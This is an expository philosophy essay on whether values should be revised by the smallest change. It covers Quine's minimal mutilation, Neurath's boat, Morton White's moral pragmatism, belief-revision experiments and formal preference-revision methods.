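# Minimal mutilation and Neurath's boat: should values be revised by the smallest change?

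## The web of belief, the boat at sea, and what changes when they are applied to values

The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) advised following a maxim of minimal mutilation. When an observation or an argument shows that several beliefs cannot all be true, we have to give up at least one, but we should disturb the rest as little as possible. Quine was fond of an image from Otto Neurath (1882–1945), an Austrian economist and social reformer in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active in the 1920s and 1930s. Neurath compared inquirers to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea because they have no dock where they can take it apart.

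Both men were concerned with knowledge, especially scientific knowledge, but similar problems arise for values. A person may find that two of her commitments conflict in a case she had never considered. A society may discover that one of its rules rests on a factual mistake. An artificial agent with a goal about one kind of thing may acquire a better model of the world in which that kind of thing does not appear. Conservative value revision is the policy of changing one's values in such cases only as much as the conflict or discovery requires. The policy is attractive because it preserves as much as possible of what one cares about, but some of what it preserves may be wrong.

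### Beliefs as a web

Quine described our beliefs as a web, or sometimes a fabric, that touches experience only at its edges. Observation reports lie at the edge, general laws lie further in, and mathematics and logic lie at the centre. We cannot test an interior belief on its own, because it yields predictions only together with other beliefs. When a prediction fails, we learn that something in the group is false, but not which belief it is.

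*Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić 2024) gives an everyday example. A speaker at an international conference sweats profusely through his lecture. Everyone in the hall sees it, but some may put it down to nerves and others to poor preparation, the strain of a foreign language or bad air. To turn this into a conflict of beliefs, suppose a listener believes that the speaker is calm, that the hall is cool, and that calm people in cool halls do not sweat. She then sees him sweating, and her four beliefs cannot all be true. She can conclude that he is nervous, or that the hall is stuffier than she thought. She can give up her generalisation about sweat. She can decide that her eyes deceived her and that he has spilled his water. Most drastically, she can keep all four beliefs and change logic so that they no longer contradict each other. Each of these changes restores consistency, so consistency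 gives her no reason to prefer any of them.

The maxim is meant to help her choose. Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, traces it through Quine's writings, from a remark of 1950 about our "conservative preference for revisions which disturb the system least" to the "maxim of minimum mutilation" of 1970. Changing her mind about the air in one room would disturb almost nothing else she believes, while changing her logic would disturb her reasoning about everything. But the maxim can't help her choose between the stuffy hall and the nervous speaker, because those two revisions would disturb her other beliefs about equally, so she will have to go and feel the air.

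Carlson argues that rejecting a law of logic is a large change because people lose their reason for the conclusions they used it to reach. If mathematicians rejected the law of excluded middle, according to which every statement is either true or not true, they would have to find new proofs or give up theorems. The loss of the law's instances matters less, because someone can reject a generalisation and keep most of its instances. A person who has seen one black swan still believes that the other swans she knows are white. Likewise, she can reject excluded middle and still accept "Tom is tall or Tom is not tall" because Tom is tall. She would lose only the instances she had accepted on the strength of the law alone, and someone who prefers an economical theory might welcome that. On this account, a revision is large when much depends on the part removed, however few sentences change.

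Quine thought that people strongly resist giving up observation reports, as they do logic, because without these reports the whole system of beliefs would lose contact with experience. He called this reason somewhat opposite to the one for protecting logic. A belief's priority is its resistance to removal when something must go, and beliefs can evidently have high priority for quite different reasons.

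Quine also weighed smallness of change against other considerations. His textbook with J. S. Ullian, *The Web of Belief*, lists five virtues of a hypothesis, which the philosopher Peter Levine summarises in *envisioning morality as a network*. A conservative hypothesis conflicts with few previous beliefs, a modest one assumes little, a simple one has few and uncomplicated parts, a general one covers many cases, and a refutable one would fail if certain things happened. These virtues can conflict. Levine notes that a hypothesis often gains generality by becoming less modest. Conservatism can also conflict with simplicity. An old law with a long list of exceptions may preserve more of what people believed than a single new law that fits every case, yet the new law may still be better. Quine and Ullian give no formula for weighing the virtues and leave it to judgement. So even in science, where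 the maxim of minimal mutilation fits best, other virtues can outweigh conservatism, and anyone who applies the maxim to values ought to consider those virtues too.

### The ship on the open sea

Neurath first used the ship in 1913, in an essay on the economics of war, to criticize scholars who claim to have built a complete and faultless system from indisputable premises. In a lecture the same year he criticized their forerunner, René Descartes, who in 1637 had likened the reform of his opinions to pulling down a house and rebuilding it from the foundations. Descartes recommended provisional rules for everyday conduct in the meantime: keep to the customs of the country and, like a traveller lost in a forest, choose one direction and hold to it. *The Uses of Rationality* (Poettinger, 2017) sets out Neurath's reply that thinking needs provisional rules just as conduct does. A person's picture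 of the world is a net of connected propositions, many of which come from her upbringing and the people around her. By reasoning she can replace one or a few of these propositions, but never all, because a lifetime is too short.

Descartes wanted to rebuild all his beliefs from the ground up, but he temporarily exempted his morals.

The fullest early version of the image is in Neurath's 1921 polemic against Oswald Spengler's prophecy of the decline of the West. When the sailors remove a beam, they must replace it at once, using the rest of the ship as support. Neurath wrote that with old beams and driftwood, "the ship can be shaped entirely anew, but only by ...". In his 1944 version, the sailors turn a clumsy, rounded vessel into a slender one shaped like a fish. They work during storms, they disagree about the design, and nobody can foresee how the rebuilding will end.

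Neurath's phrase "entirely anew" separates him from Quine's maxim, even though Quine chose a sentence about the ship as the motto of *Word and Object* (1960) and came back to it for decades. Neurath requires only that enough of the ship remain at every moment for the sailors to stand on. Beyond that they may change as much as they like, and the sailors in his 1944 version rebuild to get a better shape, without waiting for a plank to rot. Quine's maxim limits each change to what is needed to remove a conflict. A crew that replaced half the deck in an afternoon could satisfy Neurath's condition, but it would break Quine's maxim if replacing one plank would have been enough. Neither man limits the total change, so a crew that always makes the smallest possible repair may still, after enough years, have replaced every original plank.

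Neurath's account of how to handle a contradiction leaves the same freedom. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932) he imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With the left hand Kalon records that at 3:16 he perceived nothing in the room except a table, and with the right that he perceived nothing except a bird. Science cannot use both reports and may have to drop both, so even an observation report can be dropped. Neurath pictured a sorting machine that rings a bell whenever a new report contradicts the accepted laws and reports. Whoever hears the bell must either exchange the offending report for another "or rebuild the entire machine". He expressed no preference for the smaller change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* explains that, where reasons leave the choice open, he thought people need an "auxiliary motive" from outside the argument,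 which might be a goal, a convention or the drawing of lots. He could be conservative in practice. Poettinger quotes a 1917 essay in which he hoped his reconstruction of economics would keep as much of the past tradition as possible, but he was describing one piece of work and did not make this a general rule.

Zovko and Renić think the comparison is a bad one. They object that crews can repair ships this way only in dock, because at sea the water comes in as soon as someone takes out a plank. They also find it embarrassing that two declared empiricists rest a theory of knowledge on a picture any sailor would laugh at. They may be right about ships, but this does little harm to the claim Neurath used the ship to illustrate, which is that inquirers have no dock. If repairs at sea are impossible, inquirers are in worse trouble than Neurath supposed, but that does not give them a dock. To refute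 him, someone would have to show that people can start afresh. The German philosopher Paul Lorenzen believed something close to this. Zovko and Renić quote his suggestion that we imagine ourselves swimming without a boat and work out how we could have built one.

The objection does raise a possibility that the image of the boat tends to hide, which is that some parts of a system may have to be replaced together. The old and new arrangements may both work while every halfway stage is worse than either. Neurath was aware of this, since he demanded that the new beam go in at once and in 1944 warned the sailors against opening a dangerous leak. If the halfway stages are bad enough, a preference for small steps will keep people in the old arrangement permanently, even if all of them would choose the new one.

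### Keeping a belief because one has it

People sometimes confuse minimal mutilation and Neurath's boat with epistemic conservatism, the view that holding a belief already gives one some reason, or at least permission, to keep it. Epistemic conservatism is a claim about justification, and it applies even when nothing is in conflict. On this view, a woman who has forgotten where she learned that her grandfather was born in Graz may go on believing it. Minimal mutilation applies only once something must change, and it ranks the possible changes. Someone can accept it merely because large revisions are laborious and risky, without thinking that holding a belief helps to justify it. An epistemic conservative can also think that a strong enough discovery should overturn half of physics. Neurath's point was about what inquirers are able to do. We must stand on some planks while we replace others,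 but this is no evidence that the planks we stand on are sound. The arguments over epistemic conservatism matter most when someone proposes a deliberate change to human nature, and they can wait until the discussion of such proposals.

### What is different about values

The most obvious difference is at the edge of the web, where beliefs meet observation. The listener who suspects the air in the hall can look at a thermometer, and so can a colleague who suspects the speaker's nerves. They will read the same number whatever they expected. Nothing tests "cruelty is wrong" quite as the thermometer tests "the hall is stuffy". The nearest thing is a person's reaction to a particular case, such as her horror at a story of torture, but that reaction is already an evaluation and tends to change along with her other values. Quine and Ullian themselves, in the last pages of their book, resorted to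 comparing moral education to the training of taste. Much of the maxim's appeal in science comes from contact with observation, because scientists have good reason to protect a large body of theory that has met a great many observations successfully. A large body of values may have served people well for centuries, but whether it has is partly a question about values.

Two values can also clash without either being mistaken, whereas if two beliefs contradict each other, one of them is false, so Kalon's table and bird cannot both stay. Levine's example is a person who holds that all human beings count for the same and who also cares most about her own loved ones. He would have her keep both values and mark the connection between them as an unresolved tension. If he is right, the smallest change is sometimes no change at all, and the demand for consistency that prompts revision in Quine's account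 has less force for values. Levine draws on two British philosophers who thought consistency overrated as an aim in ethics. Simon Blackburn objected that pursuing consistency only makes a person's present attitudes fit together, while real improvement often means acquiring new ones through more imagination or wider sympathy. Bernard Williams complained that ethical theory cuts back our ethical ideas as if we had too many, when in his view we have too few. Blackburn's criticism counts against conservative value revision, which also starts from a person's present attitudes and tries to alter as little as possible. Williams's counts against simplicity, the rival aim of having few and general values, and so gives the conservative some support.

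New facts can give someone reason to revise a value, as can a conflict with another value. Suppose a man has spent years honouring an ancestor and learns that the ancestor never existed. The discovery leaves his wish to honour the ancestor without an object, but does not contradict it as the sweat contradicted the listener's beliefs. He might drop the wish, transfer it to a real ancestor, or decide that he had cared for the family all along. It is hard to say which of these changes him least.

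A change of values is also harder to judge than a change in scientific beliefs. Thomas Uebel's introduction to Neurath's *Economic Writings* (2004) stresses that for Neurath scientists make their own criteria for accepting a theory, and must reassess them from time to time or turn dogmatic. Still, a community of scientists that adopts a foolish criterion will sooner or later make bad predictions and notice. A person who changes her values has no such check. She may find the change wrong by her old values and right by her new ones, and neither set is a neutral standard. She can't settle the question by looking at how well things turned out, because the two sets may also differ on what counts as turning out well.

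How far Quine's advice applies to values depends on three questions. The first is how to measure the size of a change. If the size of a change in beliefs depends on how much rests on the part removed, what is the corresponding quantity for values? One could count the choices a person would now make differently, the comparisons between options that have reversed, or the reasons she has had to give up. These measures can disagree, and until someone settles on one, "the smallest change" doesn't identify a particular revision. The second question is whether it is rational to prefer small changes. Even with an agreed measure, smallness might count in favour of a revision in its own right, only save trouble, or reflect a bias towards whatever one already values. The third question concerns ad hoc patches, which remove one conflict but have no independent support and no bearing on other cases. Small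 repairs are often patches, and a patch can preserve a mistaken value for generations. It can also protect a sound value from a clever but confused objection, and the people making the repair may be unable to tell at the time which they are doing.

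## A moral argument whose conclusion someone cannot accept

Morton White, a colleague of Quine's at Harvard, thought that values do have something like a thermometer. From 1956 onwards he argued that moral and factual beliefs form one web, and that feelings of obligation test it as observations test a scientific theory. In *What Is and What Ought to Be Done* (1981) he applied the idea to an argument about abortion, which Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White’s Moral Pragmatism*, examines in detail. Slightly reworded, it has three premises:

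1. Anyone who takes the life of a human being does something wrong.
2. This woman took the life of the foetus in her womb.
3. A living foetus in a woman's womb is a human being.

It follows that she took a human life and did something wrong. But when she thinks about it, she does not feel that it was wrong. White compared her to a scientist who expects litmus paper to turn red and sees it turn green. Her feeling, like the colour of the paper, shows that at least one belief in a group must be given up, and her group includes both moral and factual beliefs.

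### What she could give up

She could drop the rule against killing altogether. She could still condemn killings she objects to on other grounds, but she would lose her reason for condemning those she has never considered individually. More likely, she would narrow the rule by adding exceptions. She would then have to say what the exceptions are, and her answer would affect her views on self-defence, war and the care of the dying.

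She could deny the second premise, which is a matter of fact. She might say that the foetus had already died, or that the doctor took its life and she only consented. The first claim would require no change to her values, but medical records might refute it. The second would have wider implications than she might like, since it would also help to excuse anyone who hires a killer.

She could deny the third premise and hold that a foetus is not yet a human being. The rule against killing would then stay word for word as it was. She would need another account of when a human being begins, however, and that account would affect what she thinks about frozen embryos, premature babies, and a man who ends a pregnancy by attacking the mother. (Doctors and lawmakers made a similar move when they kept a moral rule and redefined death.)

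She could reject the logic that leads from the premises to the conclusion, but that would unsettle everything else she infers in the same way. Or she could give up the feeling. Pihlström (2011) explains in *Morton White's Philosophy of Culture* that White allowed this too, because he thought reports of feeling were as fallible as any others. She might decide that she did do wrong, and that what she took for a clear conscience was only relief. That would restore consistency without changing any of her principles or factual beliefs, but she would then have reason to question her other moral feelings.

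White's most contentious claim was that a moral judgement may entitle someone to change her description of the facts, though Pihlström adds that such situations are rare. Such an inference can be reasonable, even though it sounds like wishful thinking. Müller (2020), in *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, gives an example. Suppose we are convinced that our gardener never does wrong and that killing a human being is always wrong. It follows that the gardener did not kill the cook, so if a detective has evidence that he did, we may suspect a mistake in the evidence. This is reasonable because a man's character is evidence of what he has done. The woman's clear conscience is not evidence about embryos in that way. If it entitles her to deny the third premise, that must be because "human being" is partly a moral term there, marking out the creatures the rule protects.

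Müller also runs his example in the other direction. If we watch the gardener kill the cook, we learn that one of our two convictions is false without appealing to feeling. So observation can expose an error in a mixed body of beliefs. But it will hardly ever force us to give up the rule, because we can always think less of the gardener instead. White's feelings of obligation seem to bear on the rule more directly, so it matters whether they are a good test.

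### Can a feeling do the work of an observation?

In "On the Nature of Moral Values" (1978), his only essay devoted to ethics, Quine regretted the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". Alican (2021), in *Quine on Ethics*, takes the complaint to cover evidence, justification, truth and objectivity, and traces all of it to a difference in observation. A chemist can check a prediction against events that do not depend on his theory, but we can judge an act only by the moral standards we already have. A scientific theory therefore keeps some claim to correspond to the world, while a moral code can only be coherent.

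Quine also had a theory of where the standards come from. We are born liking pleasure and disliking pain. We learn that some acts lead to things we like, and in time we come to value those acts for themselves. Other people speed this up with rewards and punishments. Because they press hard for conformity in morals, members of a society agree more about right and wrong than about sensual pleasures or art. But training differs between households, and more between cultures. On this account, the woman's feeling reflects her upbringing.

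In 1986 Quine replied to White and gave a more exact reason. We test theories against observation sentences such as "It's raining", which all speakers of the language accept when they face the same scene. The best moral candidate he could offer was "That's outrageous", said on seeing someone steal a wreath or beat a disabled man. Even if every witness agreed in those cases, people also say it of acts that look harmless to anyone who lacks further information. For example, a man's sale of a watch is outrageous only to those who know that his brother lent it to him.

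White answered that this is a matter of degree. Scientists measuring wavelengths may say "That's green" because of an instrument reading that other people would not understand, and the sentence still counts as part of science. Scientists also reject observation reports that conflict with too much else they accept, so the fact that we sometimes overrule moral feelings does not count against those feelings in particular.

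The philosopher Owen Flanagan thought "outrageous" was a poor example for Quine to pick, because it covers too many kinds of thing. People agree much better about "cruel", and Flanagan thought that "It is cruel of that man to torture" his victim is nearly as observational as "That's a rabbit". Jay Campbell objected that although every witness can see the torture, whether they call it cruel still depends on what else they believe. Sinclair rejects this objection because Quine later accepted that all observation sentences depend somewhat on background beliefs. For Sinclair, what matters is whether a child could get a good way towards using a sentence correctly just by responding to what is in front of her. He doubts that she could with "cruel", but thinks she could with "That's bad", given suitable prompting from her parents.

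The prompting is the weak point. Parents teach children to say "It's raining" too, but rain wets the washing whatever the parents taught. A child who learns to say "That's bad" of marriage outside the faith may grow up among people who all say it, with no comparable evidence to correct them, so their agreement shows only that they had the same training. Alican makes a related point against Flanagan, who also proposed testing a moral code by the consequences of acting on it. Alican objects that we need values to tell the good consequences from the bad ones.

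### If feelings come from the web

Sinclair concedes much of this about feelings of obligation. On White's own account, a moral principle connects what the woman perceives to what she feels. Her feeling therefore depends on her other beliefs, so it can't be the independent check White wanted. Sinclair would keep it as one consideration among others, giving it more weight the better it fits her other beliefs.

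Minimal mutilation therefore gives less guidance about values than it does in science, where observations keep the edge of the web of belief more or less fixed. Someone who wanted to change her principles as little as possible could discount every feeling that conflicted with them, and she would never learn anything from her conscience. If she protected every feeling instead, she would have to rewrite her principles whenever her mood changed.

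The feelings themselves may be unreliable. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* describes an experiment in which a survey covertly reversed some of the moral positions people had just taken, and many of them failed to notice. If they had dependable gut feelings about these matters, the reversed statements should have felt wrong.

Still, a feeling can be a product of the web and also carry information. The woman's feeling conflicts with the three premises, so it came from some other part of her upbringing or experience, perhaps from seeing friends through their pregnancies. It may reflect something that the general rule leaves out. It is therefore some evidence, though weaker than a thermometer reading, and she has to decide how much weight to give it before the maxim can help her.

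### Why the maxim does not pick a premise

If she decides to trust the feeling, she still has to choose which premise to give up. Counting sentences leaves the three tied, since dropping any one is enough. Formal measures of change can break some such ties. She could also ask how much depends on each premise, but that varies from one woman to another. A pacifist may have built her life around the rule against killing. A woman whose church teaches that a human being begins at conception cannot drop the third premise without doubting the church. Both could follow the maxim and give up different premises.

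The wording of the rule matters too. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, distinguish universal generalisations, such as "Lying is always wrong", from generic ones, such as "Lying is wrong". A generic can be true despite many exceptions. "Snakes are venomous", for example, is true although only 15 per cent of snake species are. If the woman only ever believed the generic claim that taking human life is wrong, the conclusion does not follow and she has nothing to revise.

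Lerner and Leslie suspect that people often accept false universal rules in morality because they confuse them with true generics. Some of their evidence comes from a study in which four-year-olds looked at pictures of eight imaginary animals, such as "gorps", only six of which had curly hair. In 51 per cent of trials the children agreed with statements such as "All gorps have curly hair", but in only 21 per cent did they agree that all of *these* gorps did. The adults in the study did not make this mistake, though Lerner and Leslie think adults can make it when the task is harder.

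Even if the evidence doesn't single out one repair, the repairs may not all be equally correct. Roger Gibson, a leading expositor of Quine, made this point about science before he joined the debate with Flanagan in 1988. Alican reports that Gibson took underdetermination to concern the evidence for a theory and to leave open whether the theory is true. Likewise, one answer to whether a foetus is a human being may be correct, even if the woman can't work it out from anything she knows or feels.

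People who want a definite answer therefore add weights. Many of them call their method reflective equilibrium, which means revising principles and judgements about cases in light of each other until they fit. Nelson Goodman said of inductive reasoning that we amend a rule when we are unwilling to accept an inference it yields, and reject an inference when we are unwilling to amend the rule it violates. Norman Daniels would typically have us revise a general theory only if we can give it up more easily than the judgement that conflicts with it. Weights like these do pick out a premise, but they pick the one the woman is most willing to give up, so they protect any prejudice she is firmly attached to.

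Centrality is a less personal reason to give a belief weight. Müller compares a physicist's belief in the conservation of energy with a pacifist's belief that every violent conflict has a peaceful way out. A physicist who meets an apparent perpetual-motion machine looks for an overlooked form of energy, and a pacifist whose first proposal fails makes another. Each protects their principle because it guides the search for answers. Müller thinks they should abandon it if it keeps hindering fruitful responses to experience, but he offers no algorithm for telling when that has happened.

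Other philosophers weigh the support for each claim. Michael Huemer holds that if a claim seems true to someone, she has at least some justification for believing it until she finds a reason to doubt it. This gives some support both to the rule against killing and to the woman's verdict on her own case. Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that we might do best to ignore such verdicts, since they probably derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex and the needs of societies that no longer exist. Lerner and Leslie would keep the verdict unless she has an independent reason to doubt it, because a narrower rule would fit more of her judgements. These weights determine which premise is rejected, and the arguments for them do not depend on the size of the change.

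### Which sentence people drop

Psychologists have tested a simpler version of the woman's choice on experimental subjects, using factual beliefs. Elio and Pelletier, in *Belief Change as Propositional Update* (1997), begin with an example in which you believe that a colleague stays at a certain hotel whenever she is in New York and the Rangers are playing at home. You think both things are true this weekend, but when you ring the hotel, she is not there. You can give up the rule about her habits, doubt that she is in New York, or doubt that there is a home game.

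In their first experiment, 120 students at the University of Alberta solved problems of this kind. In one, set on an alien world, any ancient ruin with a force field has inhabitants called Pylons, and the tallest ruin has no Pylons, so it has no force field. The students then had to accept a report that it does have a force field, and choose between three revised sets of beliefs. Across all the problems, students kept the rule and changed the particular fact in only 22 per cent of choices. In the rest they gave up the rule, and in about half of those they also left the fact uncertain. Students who worked with stories kept the rule less often than those given meaningless symbols.

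In a third experiment, 35 students read problems on more ordinary subjects, such as the admission rules of a photography club. On one type of problem, they gave up the rule in 82 per cent of their choices. On another type, a further belief depended on the conclusion the students had just lost. In 81 per cent of choices they stopped holding that belief too, although consistency did not require it. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may care more about which beliefs depend on which than about how many they change. This fits Carlson's account of the web, in which the size of a revision depends on what rests on the part removed.

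The last two experiments compared people's choices with four definitions of minimal change from computer science. In one problem, students first learned that A, B and C were all true, and then that either A was false and the other two true, or A was true and the other two false. On the simplest definition, they should conclude that A is false, because that reverses one belief rather than two. Of the 120 students given two possible answers, only 10 per cent chose that one. The others left open which possibility was true, in line with two of the definitions. When another 43 students were given four possible answers, 46 per cent declared A, B and C all uncertain, which discarded information they had. Hardly any of the 120 students followed a single definition in all five of their problems.

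Whether people ignore minimal mutilation when they choose between a rule and a fact depends on how one measures a change. Suppose we represent someone's beliefs as a picture of how particular things stand. A student who learns about the force field alters one detail of the picture, and the rule no longer fits it. To save the rule, she would have to alter a second detail and put Pylons in the ruin. By this measure, giving up the rule is the smaller change. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much information is lost. A rule covers many cases, so giving it up loses more information than giving up one fact, and in their first two studies they count giving up the rule as non-minimal.

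In the first of Vasileiou and colleagues' online studies, 62 people explained contradictions in everyday stories, such as a worried person concentrating well despite the rule that worried people find it hard to concentrate. Most participants offered a reason why the rule might fail, for example that some people cope well with worry. Of the classifiable explanations, 83 per cent changed the rule. A second group of 60 read explanations of this kind and then revised their beliefs, and 86 per cent of their revisions were non-minimal. For a third group, also of 60, the researchers broke each rule into separate statements about particular cases so that they could count the changes. In this group, 67 per cent of revisions went further than consistency required. On problems where one change would have been enough, people made between two and three on average. In related experiments reported in *Human-Aware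 Belief Revision* (2024), 92 per cent of revisions were non-minimal.

These figures exaggerate the departure from the maxim. The second and third groups had an explanation in front of them, and the researchers told the second group that it came from a trustworthy source. Anyone who accepts that people with good coping strategies can concentrate when worried has to change the rule about worried people. Some of the extra changes may be the smallest that the explanation allows.

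The results support the idea that people look for an explanation first. Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi (2004), in *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency*, proposed that when a fact contradicts people's beliefs, they retract something and use their causal knowledge to work out what led to the inconsistency. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005), in *The evaluation of diagnostic explanations for inconsistencies*, argued that an ideal explanation is a causal chain. Walsh and Johnson-Laird (2009) continued this work, measuring revision by the number of beliefs that change. But the group's own summary, *Explanatory reasoning*, acknowledges that people who have a plausible explanation, true or not, may overlook an inconsistency altogether.

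The woman in White's example faces the same trade-off. If she adds "except in my case" to the rule against killing, she makes a tiny, ad hoc change that doesn't help her with any other case. If she decides that killing is wrong because it deprives someone of a future they want, she can explain why the rule failed, but she also unsettles her views about newborn babies and perhaps about cattle. The second change is much larger, and it gives her and her critics far more to argue about.

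### Tests on moral beliefs

In all those experiments, the participants had accepted the sentences a few minutes earlier because someone told them to. Elio and Pelletier point out that accepting a sentence this way is not the same as believing it, and moral convictions are often much older and stronger.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested a conviction that people already held. They used the Transplant case, in which someone could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, yet most people also agree that in matters of life and death one should always do whatever saves the most lives. In the study, 195 people judged a series of short stories online. The last story was Transplant for one group and had no moral content for the other. Everyone then marked on a slider how far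 they agreed with the principle. The Transplant group agreed with it less than the other group, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Among the 67 people who came back about six hours later, the gap was still about 0.6 standard deviations.

So the participants also adjusted a general moral rule to fit a judgement about a particular case. But the design could hardly have shown the opposite, because they gave their verdict on Transplant only once, before they saw the principle. Anyone who then changed her mind about the transplant would have gone unnoticed. The slider also recorded weaker agreement with the principle, which is a milder change than giving it up.

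Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell have claimed that there is plenty of evidence that people revise their moral opinions to make them consistent. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* traces this evidence to three papers, all about how the order of the stories affects people's answers. Other work suggests that moral judgements often change for no particular reason. In the studies that *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* describes, people judged the same dilemmas on several occasions. Those who changed an answer once were more likely to change again, and people who said they had thought more about a case or discussed it accounted for few of the changes. Horne and colleagues had a comparison group, so wavering alone is unlikely to explain their result, at least over six hours.

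None of these experiments gave people White's full choice, in which a moral rule and a factual premise lead to a conclusion they cannot accept. We therefore don't know how many would keep the rule and revise the factual premise.

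## Reversing one preference: how the size of a change is measured

In the experiments on factual beliefs, whether people had made the smallest change depended on how the researchers counted. Values raise the same problem, even in a simple case. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, consider someone who ranks item 1 above item 2 and item 2 above item 3, and who must now accept that 3 is better than 1. Suppose the items are charities in a woman's will. She has ranked a hospice (1) above a school (2) and the school above an animal shelter (3), but she now thinks the shelter should get more than the hospice.

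She can't simply add this to what she thought before. The shelter would then beat the hospice, the hospice would beat the school and the school would beat the shelter, so her preferences would go round in a circle and no charity would come first. If she keeps the new comparison, she has to give up some of the old ones.

### Repairing a ranking step by step

Haret and Wallner distinguish her direct comparisons, 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, from the comparison she inferred from them, 1 over 3. They assume that each direct comparison, like a belief in Quine's web, has a priority. She then proceeds as follows:

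1. She accepts the new comparison.
2. She keeps every old comparison that is not part of a circle.
3. She goes through the other direct comparisons, starting with the one that has the highest priority, and restores each of them unless it would complete a circle.

With three charities, every old comparison is part of the circle, so the second step keeps none of them. If 1 over 2 has the higher priority, she restores it and gets the ranking 3, 1, 2. She can't also restore 2 over 3, because that would complete the circle. If 2 over 3 has the higher priority, she gets 2, 3, 1. A museum (4) that came last in the old ranking would stay last in either case, because none of its comparisons are part of the circle.

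If the two comparisons have equal priority, she tries to restore both together, fails, and loses both. She then prefers the shelter to the hospice and has no view about where the school ranks. This treats the two comparisons equally, but she has given up more than she needed to, since she could have kept either one.

Haret and Wallner also propose four postulates that any reasonable method should satisfy. Under the first, the new ranking must contain no circles, and she must build it from the new comparison and her old direct comparisons, adding only what follows from them. So she may not decide that the shelter is better than the school while having no view about the hospice and the school, because nothing she started with supports that. Under the second, she must keep whatever is not part of a circle.

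The other two postulates make her choices stable. Roughly, if she learns two things at once, she should end up with the ranking she would have reached by revising for one and then simply adding the other, as long as the other is consistent with the revised ranking. (One postulate forbids her to end up with more than this, and the other forbids less.) Suppose she ranks four charities 1, 2, 3, 4, learns that 4 is better than 1, and chooses to keep 1 over 2. If she had also received confirmation that 3 is better than 4, she would have had to choose between 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, and she should have kept 1 over 2 again.

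She can break these last two postulates even when she follows the procedure correctly. Suppose she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, and gives these comparisons priority in that order. If she learns only that 4 is better than 1, she restores the first two and gets 4, 1, 2, 3. If she also learns at the same time that 3 is better than 1, she restores 1 over 2 but can't restore 2 over 3, because it would complete a circle. She can then restore 3 over 4, which gives 3, 4, 1, 2. She keeps her lowest-priority comparison because the extra information blocked a higher-priority one. Haret and Wallner do not consider this a mistake, and they apply the two postulates only to pieces of information that are "coordinated", meaning roughly that the second piece does not prevent her from restoring any combination of old comparisons that she could have restored after the first.

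Within that restriction, they prove that anyone who follows the procedure satisfies all four postulates, and that anyone who satisfies the postulates behaves as though she were following the procedure with some hidden ranking of her comparisons. An observer could discover this ranking. To find out whether she cares more about 1 over 2 or about 3 over 4, he could persuade her that 2 is better than 3 and that 4 is better than 1. She can then keep only one of the two original comparisons, and he can see which one she drops.

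The theorem concerns coherence, and Haret and Wallner say they are not trying to dictate which choice is right. A firmly held prejudice can survive under their postulates, as it can in reflective equilibrium. They also assume that the new comparison comes from an authoritative source, so the woman has to accept it. Without that assumption, her smallest change would be to reject the new comparison and leave her will unchanged, much as the woman in White's example could have dismissed her feeling.

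### Two counts that disagree

Suppose she ranks the four charities 1, 2, 3, 4 and comes to accept only that the museum (4) is better than the hospice (1). We could measure a revision by the number of pairs it reverses, which statisticians call the Kendall tau distance. She has to reverse at least three pairs. One is the hospice and the museum. The school was below the hospice and above the museum, and it can't be both now, so she must also reverse one of those pairs. The same goes for the shelter. Alternatively, we could count how many of her three direct comparisons survive. She can keep at most two.

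| New ranking | Pairs reversed | Direct comparisons kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 |

Moving the museum to the top or the hospice to the bottom is one of the smallest changes on both counts. The counts give different results for the other two rankings. If we count reversed pairs, 2, 4, 1, 3 is one of the smallest changes and 3, 4, 1, 2 is larger, but if we count surviving direct comparisons, 3, 4, 1, 2 is one of the smallest and 2, 4, 1, 3 is larger.

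The ranking 3, 4, 1, 2 reverses more pairs, but that may not be a reason to avoid it. She might have made the whole revision for one reason, that the state should pay for hospices and schools. She therefore moved the shelter and the museum above them and kept the order within each group. It is harder to think of a reason for 2, 4, 1, 3, which looks more like an ad hoc patch.

If she follows Haret and Wallner's procedure, the result depends on which direct comparison has the lowest priority. If it is 1 over 2, she gets 2, 3, 4, 1; if it is 2 over 3, she gets 3, 4, 1, 2; and if it is 3 over 4, she gets 4, 1, 2, 3. She never gets 2, 4, 1, 3, because she would have to keep 2 over 4 and 1 over 3 for their own sake, and she only inferred those from the direct comparisons.

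Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, illustrate the same problem with fruit. Alice prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to bananas, and then learns that bananas are far healthier than apples. For them, the smallest repair removes the fewest preferences, including inferred ones. Alice has two equally small repairs: she can stop ranking pears and oranges above bananas, or stop ranking apples above pears and oranges. Their algorithm finds a smallest repair quickly, but it always breaks the tie in the same way, here by choosing the first repair, and they give no reason to think that repair is better. They also prove that finding the smallest repair that removes a whole set of preferences is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can do it in every case unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. So someone with many values to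 correct may be unable to find the smallest repair even after deciding how to measure it.

The ties arise because other options lie between the two being swapped. If someone ranks *a* above *b* above *c* and learns that *b* is better than *a*, she can swap them and leave everything else alone, because nothing lies between them. Chomicki and Song use this example in *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision* and prove that, under certain conditions, a unique smallest revision exists when no chain of intermediate options causes a conflict.

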